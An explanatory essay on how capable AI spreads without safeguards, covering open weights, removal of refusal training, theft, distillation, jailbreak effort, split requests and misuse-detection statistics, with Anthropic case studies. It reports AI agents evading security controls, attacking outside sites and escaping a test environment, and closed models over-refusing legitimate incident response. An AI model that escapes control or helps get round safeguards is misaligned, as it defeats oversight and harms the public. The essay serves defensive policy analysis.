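# How Advanced AI Reaches Criminals and States Without Its Safeguards

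## What AI safeguards are and how a model can spread without them

AI developers train their most advanced systems to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and monitoring. These safeguards exist because a system that can write software and explain laboratory work can also help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Anyone who obtains an equally capable model without the safeguards can get the same help, and the developer may never find out.

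A safeguard is any measure, built into the model or placed around it, meant to stop an AI system from helping to cause harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation to cause harm. Proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means the spread of a capability to more actors. Here, that capability is advanced AI without effective safeguards.

### Weights, and who holds them

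Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, and their abilities come from the strengths of the connections between those units. These strengths are billions of numbers called the model weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model.

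Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it needs far less compute than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a raw model into a polite assistant.

The finished weights are a file that is very expensive to produce but very cheap to copy, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and others use the model through a hosted service, such as a chat website or a connection for programmers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a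 model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while others control every dealing a customer has with it.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish a model's weights but hold back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can alter it, which is what matters for misuse.

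Publishing weights has benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, poorer institutions can build on work they could never have paid for, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Defenders sometimes need open weights too. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a joint letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

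### The layers of safeguard

The earliest safeguard comes before training, when a developer can remove data that would give a model a dangerous ability, such as virology papers or, for an image generator, pictures of naked people. The resulting gap in ability is part of the weights, so it remains when they are copied. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out biology text useful for both medicine and weapons, then tried to restore the ability with up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The models still scored low on proxy tests of bioweapons knowledge, and the filtering had not reduced their general abilities. But filtering at this scale is costly and makes errors, and Bengio and colleagues judge that it works better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour.

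Refusal training teaches an already trained model to decline harmful requests. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answers they prefer more likely. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and train the model to resist them. One project gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. This process has no natural end, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Refusal training also changes only how the model responds to requests, not its underlying knowledge, so someone else who obtains the weights can reverse the change.

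Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that companies apply during use, describes classifiers on Anthropic's servers that can refuse a request or cut off an answer as it streams out. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they require extra compute and are somewhat weak against determined attackers. Filters are not part of the model's weights. People who run open models can install their own, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, catalogues the available ones. This option suits a school or a business, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave the filter off. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of AI-generated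 sexual imagery, therefore examines protections that users cannot bypass as easily.

The company behind a hosted service can also check who its customers are and watch how they use the model. Monitoring can detect patterns across many conversations that would not be visible in a single request. Companies do this unevenly. OpenAI, for instance, advises businesses that build on its models to verify their own users, but *Beyond Training* notes that the platform does not enforce this advice. Some misuse looks too much like ordinary work to detect, and strict enforcement can shut out legitimate safety researchers.

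Finally, the company can withdraw access. After Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News. A developer can also fix a closed model for every user at once, which nobody can do for published weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which seriously hinders casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep and share them.

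| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens when someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | In the weights | Survives, and can withstand a good deal of further training |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the copy, but the new holder can remove it |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Mostly on the developer's servers | Gone, unless the new operator installs filters |
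| Account checks and monitoring | On the developer's servers | Gone |
| Withdrawal of access | On the developer's servers | No longer possible |

Safety researchers recommend stacking these layers so that one catches what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) draws them as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The drawing fits an attacker who has to get through every layer, but someone who holds the weights faces two at most and can work on those in private for as long as it takes.

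DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, accounts for this difference in the risk policy it issued in December 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the policy requires separate risk assessments for the hosted service and the release of weights, and tests without any server-side safeguards for every model that DeepSeek plans to publish.

### Four routes

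The easiest way for an offender to use capable AI is to misuse a hosted model. The offender opens an account, then disguises the purpose of the work or finds a jailbreak, and gets useful answers while all the model's safeguards are nominally in force. This access is precarious because the developer still holds the weights, can see the traffic and can close the account.

A second route is to download an open-weight model and alter it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The result is called an uncensored model. Often someone else has already made the changes, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 results for uncensored models under one search term on Hugging Face. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

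When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would alter them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The altered version still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level for biology. The test was sensible, and its result was reassuring about that model at that time, but it cannot cover better fine-tuning methods that people may later apply to the same file.

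The third route is to take a closed model's abilities from its developer. A thief who copies the weights gets a top model with only the safeguards built into the model itself, and can then remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. RAND, an American research institute, grades a developer's defences against theft on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Distillation, which requires no break-in, means training another model on a closed model's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Some researchers have got strong results with as few as 1,000 examples. The copier chooses the examples and can leave out refusals.

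A model may also lack safeguards because the developer or state that built it never added any. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a company should publish an advanced model, so one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. A state that builds a model for its own intelligence service has little reason to train it to refuse that service's requests.

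Developers in China, the source of many leading open-weight models, have lately become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after the government proposed to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. An export ban limits what foreigners can download but does not determine what the Chinese state may build or keep.

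How much the second route matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. If the gap stays that small and developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, guarding a closed model well delays the spread of its abilities by months.

### Who takes which route

Which of these routes an actor can use depends on its money, skill, compute and patience. The categories that follow are rough, and real groups can fit more than one.

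Lone offenders have little money and perhaps one good computer, so they can usually do no more than open an account or download an uncensored model. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards from an open model, but this matters less when someone else has already posted a stripped version. Lone offenders may also have the most to gain from AI. This gain is called uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other means available. An expert virologist may get little uplift from a model that would help a beginner a lot, which is why developers pay so much attention to novices in their tests.

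Organised criminals can hire skilled people and rent compute. They want to make money, so they persist with a scheme only while it is profitable, and they value a dependable tool more than a better one they may lose when a company closes their account. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and configure them. The security firm CrowdStrike has linked one such model to attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Some developers also name crime syndicates among the thieves they commit to protecting their weights from.

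Terrorist groups are often poorer and less technically skilled than successful criminal gangs. But they can be very patient, and they do not need a steady income from their attacks, so one success after many failures may be enough. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* finds that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. A model can supply instructions, but the group still has to get materials and handle them competently. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how much of a barrier this remains.

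States can attempt any route to a model without safeguards. A rich state can pay for a training run, and an intelligence service can spend years trying to steal a model, using recruited insiders if necessary. States can also pressure companies within their borders more than any gang can. If a state passed a model to a proxy or a favoured criminal group, the recipient's lack of money and compute would matter much less.

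### Misuse and loss of control

These are all cases of misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the AI system helps cause it. Loss of control is a different problem, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people who operate it. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were closer to loss of control. Ding and Anderson write that Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had eluded security controls and attacked outside websites, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

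The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Sealed test environments and better training can reduce the chance that a system escapes its operator's control. But a criminal operator would also want a system that reliably does what its operator intends.

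## Why designing AI to be beneficial does not prevent misuse

Much AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people actually want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made one of the best-known proposals of this kind in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The proposal addresses harm from machines given the wrong goal. Russell has conceded several times that it does not address people who want to cause harm.

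### Machines that defer to people

Russell starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. But people rarely manage to specify everything they care about. NZ Herald's *How can we ensure that computers do what we want* illustrates this with a care robot whose owner asks it to make the children's dinner. The fridge is empty, so the robot calculates the nutritional value of the family cat and cooks it. More capable machines could do far more damage when an objective leaves something out. They would also have a reason to resist being shut down, since a machine that is off cannot reach its objective.

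In Russell's alternative, the machine must satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are. It treats everything people do and say, including their commands, as evidence of those preferences. Russell describes this in *If We Succeed* (2022) as an "assistance game" between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that must help her get it. The robot begins with a range of guesses about what she wants, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes her.

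This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets her decide, she will allow the plan only when it is good for her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, if U is the plan's value to her, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. The advantage disappears when the robot is certain of U, and it shrinks or reverses when the owner makes mistakes about her own interests.

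The robot considers only its owner's preferences. If the owner is a fraudster, the robot learns what the fraudster wants, checks before doing anything he might dislike, and stops when he tells it to. Russell also considers robots that must weigh the interests of many people, but a fraudster would have good reason to use one that doesn't.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell supposes that researchers have overcome all the technical obstacles and asks whether humanity would then be safe. He is fairly hopeful that experts and governments could agree on standards but "less sanguine" about enforcement. He warns that the next "Dr. Evil" might remove the safeguards and deploy a badly designed system that destroys the world he meant to rule. Russell compares this to malware on a much larger scale, and he is not reassured by how the world has dealt with malware. His summary slide for a 2020 lecture, hosted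 by TU Wien, calls misuse "completely unsolved". In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (July 2023), he described to a US Senate subcommittee four lines of research into AI that is safe by design, and said that none of them addresses bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems.

### The argument step by step

Russell does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A beneficial design is a property of one system, not of AI technology as a whole.
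2. Other people can build a system without that design, or alter a system to remove it.
3. Some people who want to cause harm have a reason to do so.
4. Therefore, preventing misuse requires something outside the design.

Russell's case for premise 1 rests partly on philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to certain addresses just because it becomes a better driver. Language models are a more practical example. Russell told CNN (2023) that a model fresh from its first stage of training "has no constraints on its behavior" and will give advice on chemical weapons. Refusal training makes such answers rarer, but Russell noted in his testimony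 that it does not eliminate them.

The market rewards AI makers much more for serving their customers than for building machines that consider other people's interests. Russell leans toward the view that beneficial design could spread simply because it is good engineering. He writes on a slide on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) that this work "isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI", and in Scientific American he points to the strong economic incentive for robot makers to respect human values. Customers do want machines that understand them, so the design could well become standard. But criminals are customers too, and a machine that is good at working out what its user wants will serve them as well.

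Premise 2 covers both hacking an existing AI system and deliberately creating an unethical one, a distinction made in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017). Few organisations can afford to build a leading model from scratch, but *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a later Senate forum, calls removing safeguards from open-source models "trivially easy". So the premise holds for almost anyone when a published model has the abilities in question. When only the newest closed models have them, it holds only for a rival developer, a rich state or someone who manages to steal one.

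Premise 3 needs a qualification, because people with harmful aims need an unsafeguarded system only if the safeguarded ones get in their way. A fraudster can keep using a hosted chatbot if it writes his letters without refusing. Most criminals would also want to keep the parts of the design that make a machine obedient and reliable, and would remove only the requirement that it consider other people's interests. Russell's Dr. Evil loses control because he discards both the obedience and that requirement. A more careful villain would keep the obedience, and would benefit from research into how to keep AI under its operator's control.

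### Who would build a harmful system on purpose

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy observed that there were hundreds of papers on making AI safe but none they knew of on how someone might make it malevolent. They listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try.

Militaries might develop cyberweapons and robot soldiers, governments might use AI to control their people or bring down other governments, and corporations might use it to destroy competitors illegally. Hackers might use it to get information or money, and ordinary criminals might have an AI system take the risk and the blame for them. Doomsday cults might use AI to cause destruction, psychopaths to enter the history books, suicidal people to end their lives, and villains to rule the world. People who deny that AI is risky might carelessly build a dangerous system to prove their point, and unethical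 safety researchers might build one to justify their funding.

The list contains possible motives but no estimate of how many people have them or how capable those people are. The groups with the most money, such as states and large companies, mostly want something they can control. Those who want destruction for its own sake are probably few, and most could not pay for a large training run, so they depend on someone else's model. The paper also predates modern chatbots and is mostly about a machine that is more intelligent than people and has bad goals of its own. An AI that obediently helps a criminal is a less dramatic danger, but it requires no further breakthrough.

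Pistono and Yampolskiy point out that a malicious designer could make much progress by doing the opposite of standard safety advice. They disagree that secrecy is safer, arguing that closed software lets a malicious project work unobserved and that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to break it. But they concede that wide distribution of AI code may let people with little technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and say it is unclear how to prevent this.

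### The weakest of twenty developers

An offender needs only one source, so the least careful developer matters more than the average one. Suppose that 20 developers can each build a dangerous model, and that each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of releasing or losing it without safeguards over a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

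Real failures would not be independent. Developers use much of the same software, so one flaw could expose many of them, and a commercial panic could push several into releasing a model too early. If either all 20 failed or none did, the chance of at least one failure would be only 5%, but all 20 models would then escape together. Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one failure. Thieves who find one developer well defended may move on to another, so better security at the first raises the risk to the second. If no two developers ever failed in the same period, their 5% risks would add up to 100%, and one failure would be certain.

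The calculation also gives every developer the same risk. When the average stays the same, uneven risks make at least one failure more likely.

| Risk for each of 20 developers | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 5% each, independent | 64% |
| 5% each, all fail together or none does | 5% |
| 1% for nineteen and 81% for one (average 5%), independent | 84% |
| 1% each, independent | 18% |
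| 1% for nineteen and 50% for one, independent | 59% |

If nineteen developers are careful and one is reckless, with a risk of 81%, eliminating the risk from the careful nineteen would lower the total risk only from 84% to 81%. Reducing the reckless developer's risk to 1% would lower the total to 18%.

Common standards therefore help a great deal if they reach every developer. Russell thinks companies might accept strict standards early, because one company's failure would damage the whole industry, and he cites the automatic checks that phone apps already have to pass. But a standard that leaves out one careless developer achieves much less, as the last row shows. A flaw in a common standard can also affect every developer at once. If each developer's own risk falls to 1% but there is a 5% chance that the shared security measure fails for all of them, the total risk is about 22%.

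Pistono and Yampolskiy apply the same reasoning to treaties. They argue that someone who wanted to build a malevolent system would need only one government, perhaps that of a very small state, to stay outside an agreement, and they expect that bribery, promises of greatness or ignorance would eventually lead one to do so. This argument is weaker for present-day AI, because a small state without chips or engineers cannot become a developer just by refusing to sign. But larger states racing one another have their own reasons to stay out, and the number of capable developers may grow as costs fall. Bostrom's "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which almost anyone can make a nuclear weapon, applies the same reasoning to millions of people.

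Thousands of uncensored models are available to download, so at least one failure has already happened for weaker models. The calculation is useful for abilities that no published model has yet.

### Harmless knowledge and harmless requests

Even if every developer designed AI to be beneficial, the AI would still have to distinguish good uses from bad ones, and both often require the same knowledge. Russell's testimony cites researchers who had an AI system for discovering medicines. A program that predicts whether a molecule is toxic, so that chemists can avoid it, can use the same knowledge to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, the system generated 40,000 molecules that the researchers predicted would be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, and the prediction would have to be right.

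In computer security too, defenders have to find a weakness before they can fix it, and a description of the weakness also helps attackers. This is why the safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026. Pistono and Yampolskiy faced the problem on a small scale in their own paper. They favour the open exchange of information between hackers and defenders, but they withheld design details that would help wrongdoers, unless those details were obvious or quick to fix.

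Whether a request serves an attack or a defence often depends on the user's purpose, which may not be clear from the request. A machine built to Russell's design could ask about that purpose, but it learns what people want from what they do and what they tell it, so a user who lies gives it false evidence. The eventual victims' preferences should count too, but the victims take no part in the conversation.

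A person can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. To defraud pensioners, for example, an offender might need a letter about a change of bank details, a web page with a form, a translation into a second language and a list of local clubs for retired people. These are all normal tasks for an office assistant, and an AI system that refused them all would be useless to honest businesses. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine a malevolent AI hiding behind a corporation whose employees each do a small part of the work without knowing who controls the whole. A criminal could do the reverse and divide the work among AI systems, none of which is given the whole plan.

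Monitoring can sometimes connect the pieces of a split project, but this is much harder when the requests go to different accounts or companies. Whoever splits the project has to understand it well enough to divide it, notice mistakes in the parts and assemble them, so splitting suits a competent offender better than the novice who worries developers most. Splitting fails when an essential piece is obviously harmful.

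### Aligned to whom

Researchers call a system "aligned" when its behaviour matches what someone intends or values, but people often don't say who that someone is. This matters a great deal for misuse. For example, a security service might ask a model to pick out protesters from video of a crowd, in a country where the protest is illegal.

A model aligned to its user would help a government that wanted to misuse it. A model aligned to its developer would follow the company's policy, which might forbid such work or make an exception for a government contract. A model aligned to the law would help if it followed that government's laws, though the developer's home country may have a law against it. A model aligned to humanity would presumably refuse, but people disagree about what humanity wants. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* similarly notes that what counts as ethical in one region may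 count as unethical in another.

A developer can truthfully call a model aligned in the first sense without having done anything to prevent misuse. Such a model will not turn against its operator, but it will also carry out the operator's harmful orders. Alignment to the developer gives better protection if the developer is responsible, but it gives no protection if the developer wants to cause harm.

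Russell's theory aims to benefit humanity as a whole, including when some people are malicious. He writes in Scientific American that some humans are "just plain evil" and that machines should neither help nor imitate them. His slides for the Future of Life Institute draw on the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Russell suggests giving no weight to preferences for other people's suffering. A machine would then disregard a sadist's wish to hurt someone, but most criminals are not sadists. A fraudster wants money, which is an ordinary wish, and the victim's loss is a side effect. The machine has to weigh that loss against the fraudster's gain and refuse to help him. Russell still lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems in *If We Succeed*.

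If developers solved the problem of designing beneficial AI, criminals would have no use for the result. They would look instead for AI aligned to its user, which many honest customers also prefer to buy.

### How much good design still achieves

It is still unclear how much a good design reduces misuse. Many people who try something harmful have little skill or patience and may give up after a refusal. These novices may also gain the most from AI's help, so deterring them is valuable, at least until someone posts an equally capable uncensored model. The benefit also depends on the type of harm. A safeguard that stops nine in ten fraudsters prevents much of the fraud, but one that stops nine in ten people seeking a biological weapon may not prevent an attack, because the person who persists may be the only one who could have succeeded.

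Safeguards also make misuse more expensive and delay it. An offender who has to rent computers, hire a specialist or wait for a weaker public model may decide the scheme is no longer worth the trouble. Meanwhile, defenders can use the better model to find and repair weaknesses. Pistono and Yampolskiy think that defenders have usually outnumbered attackers, though they add that terrorists and criminals still manage to find new vulnerabilities. How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but its customers then have to install the fix. A new vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute.

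Russell's comparison with malware can support a more hopeful view than his own. Malware persists, yet people bank and shop online because antivirus tools, updates and insurance keep most losses tolerable. Tolerable losses are also a fair expectation for AI-assisted fraud, but the comparison is less reassuring for harms in which a single success could kill very many people.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves fewer harmful capabilities for a new owner to unlock, but another developer can still train on that material. Developers also cannot easily remove knowledge of software flaws from a model that is supposed to write secure software.

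The size of the problem is also uncertain. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes of rapid innovation "in the malfeasance sector". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* found some of his examples overblown and asked why a forged video of a president ordering a nuclear strike should be more dangerous than a forged memo. The reviewer had a point about the nuclear example, but he was much too relaxed about deepfake pornography. He treated it as the ordinary result of any new technology, whereas researchers now study it as a form of abuse.

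Russell looks to hardware for outside protection. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars, so chips are easier to police than software. Russell suggests computers that check each program before running it. At first, the check might only confirm that an authorised producer had signed the program. Later, each program could carry a mathematical proof of its own safety, which the computer would verify. Computers would then run only programs they could confirm as safe, whereas today they run anything not known to be malicious.

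The proposal would make Dr. Evil's task much harder, but he could still use older chips, and Russell admits that the switch would take an enormous effort from governments, industry and users. It would also leave most of the dual-use problem unsolved, because a proof about a program cannot establish what its user intends. Whoever authorises software would also gain a great deal of power. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) counts catastrophic misuse among the main ways AI could go badly wrong, but treats control by a small unelected group as an equal concern. It therefore favours restrictions that address specific, measurable risks and opposes reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few".

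## Misuse of models that stay on the developer's servers

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can add safeguards beyond the model's design. It can filter requests, monitor use, close accounts, report users to the authorities and reserve the strongest features for people it has vetted. For some models, Anthropic's listed protections against chemical and biological weapons also include a rapid-response process and a bounty programme for people who find weaknesses.

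### One request and the checks it met

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which someone asked its model Claude to help write a grant application. The proposed research would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe fever and pain, to find mutations that help it spread and escape the immune system. Such work can help vaccine designers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

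Anthropic does not offer its models in the countries concerned, but the check on the customer's location failed because the researchers used a platform that disguised where their traffic came from. The platform served dozens of life scientists. Identity checks can also fail, because an offender can use someone else's account. In another case, a criminal group ran attacks for about three weeks using an access key stolen from a legitimate customer.

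The next check, Anthropic's classifier, is a filter that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, and it blocked every exchange connected with the application. But a filter can only assess the text it receives. When an Iranian operator asked Claude for help with malicious software, Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the operator had divided the work into smaller sessions.

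A refusal also applies to only one company's model. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude later wrote much of the code for an improved version, after the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The grant application involved both worrying research and a military institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further, even though the classifier had already worked as intended, and found the platform. They could learn only a limited amount about it because it used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Businesses have good reasons to buy such a service, such as protecting patients' data, but it leaves investigators with little to read afterwards.

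Anthropic then banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and notified governments and the other affected AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and Claude was helping to edit the results of the chikungunya research. The new texts described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the grant application had proposed a gain of function.

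Even a permanent ban cannot undo the help a user has already received. One user, probably a consultant, had Claude design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system uses models on local machines and does not need Claude.

The last check is fixing weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company uses what it learns from each investigation to improve them. But the company can fix only the weaknesses it knows about. In the chikungunya case, the checks kept the researchers from getting help with one document and exposed a large platform, but did not stop the researchers from using Claude.

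### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

Jailbreaks persist in all leading models, so testers measure how long it takes to find one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The effort varied a great deal between developers and between subjects, and biology was among the better-defended subjects.

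Seven hours is a long time for a curious novice, but a hired expert can finish the work in a day. The figure also understates the difficulty for offenders, because testers who work with a developer's permission can usually keep trying, whereas an offender who makes hundreds of failed attempts may lose the account. However, an expert has to succeed only once and can then pass the method to people who could never have found it. The protection this delay provides therefore depends on how soon the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

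Filters called classifiers probably account for much of the improvement. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by about 24%.

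Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got the model to answer the forbidden questions at all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reported a design that needed less computing power and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

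These are strong results, but they come from the company that makes the filters and cover only a narrow subject. Few honest customers need detailed help with chemical weapons, so a strict filter on that subject annoys few people. Fraud is much harder to filter because a fraudulent letter can look exactly like an honest one.

### Why most alarms are false

A popular service handles so many legitimate requests that even a very accurate detector of misuse mostly flags innocent users. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 1,000 of 100 million conversations are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 950 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

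At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 8,400 hours to read them all. Catching every malicious conversation would hardly change the share of alarms that are false, since there are only 50 more to catch. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would help much more, but about nine in ten alarms would still be false.

How a developer can respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If the developer only blocks an answer, an innocent user can rephrase the question or give up, which is annoying but usually tolerable. Closing the accounts of 100,000 innocent users or reporting them to the police would be indefensible. Developers therefore combine an alarm with other signals before they take serious action.

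One way is to run a second check on the flagged conversations. If this check flags 80% of the malicious ones and 1% of the others, it leaves 760 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers could manage that number, but the developer would miss 240 malicious conversations instead of 50.

The developer can do even better by looking at whole accounts. Suppose every account holds 20 conversations and the 1,000 malicious ones come from 50 accounts. If the developer investigates only accounts with at least three alarms, it will almost certainly find all 50. If false alarms are random, only about six of the five million innocent accounts will have that many.

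| What triggers an investigation | Malicious cases found | Innocent cases flagged | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm on a conversation | 950 of 1,000 conversations | About 100,000 conversations | 0.9% |
| An alarm confirmed by a second, independent check | 760 of 1,000 conversations | About 1,000 conversations | 43% |
| Three alarms on one account | Almost all of 50 accounts | About 6 accounts | About 89% |

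In practice, however, false alarms are not random. A virologist or a security analyst may set one off every working day, so far more than six innocent accounts would have three alarms, and most would belong to experts. Offenders can also spread their work over many accounts so that none stands out. Resellers make misuse even harder to detect by mixing many customers' requests in one account, and some also serve companies that query a model in bulk to copy it.

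Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and a classifier reading one chat could not have detected the deception, which lay in what the apps told their users.

Human investigators can bring in this kind of outside knowledge. Anthropic gets leads from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks. It found them through both automated safeguards and staff investigations. The number is a poor measure of total misuse because nobody can count the accounts that Anthropic missed.

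### The investigators whom closed models refused

False alarms can block legitimate work, as in July 2026, when leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

To reconstruct a break-in, investigators have to ask what each part of the intruder's commands and code was meant to do. An attacker might ask a model the same questions, so a stricter filter would block more of the investigators' questions.

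Hugging Face could turn to open-weight models, but a hospital or town council might not have the hardware or staff to run one. It would then have to do without AI when a few hours' delay could let an intruder copy more data.

Developers can reduce the burden of safeguards on legitimate users by vetting users in advance and giving approved ones fewer restrictions. A security team approved beforehand could start work immediately in an emergency. But small organisations may find it hard to qualify, and approved accounts become more valuable to steal. Vetting is also better at confirming users' identities than their intentions.

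### What Anthropic disclosed about biology

All of these difficulties appear in the biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. The chikungunya application was one of five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support developing biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

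One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections, and a version that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic. The research plan included introducing mutations linked to airborne spread. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. If that is right, the safeguards substantially reduced how much Claude helped, though they did not stop the work.

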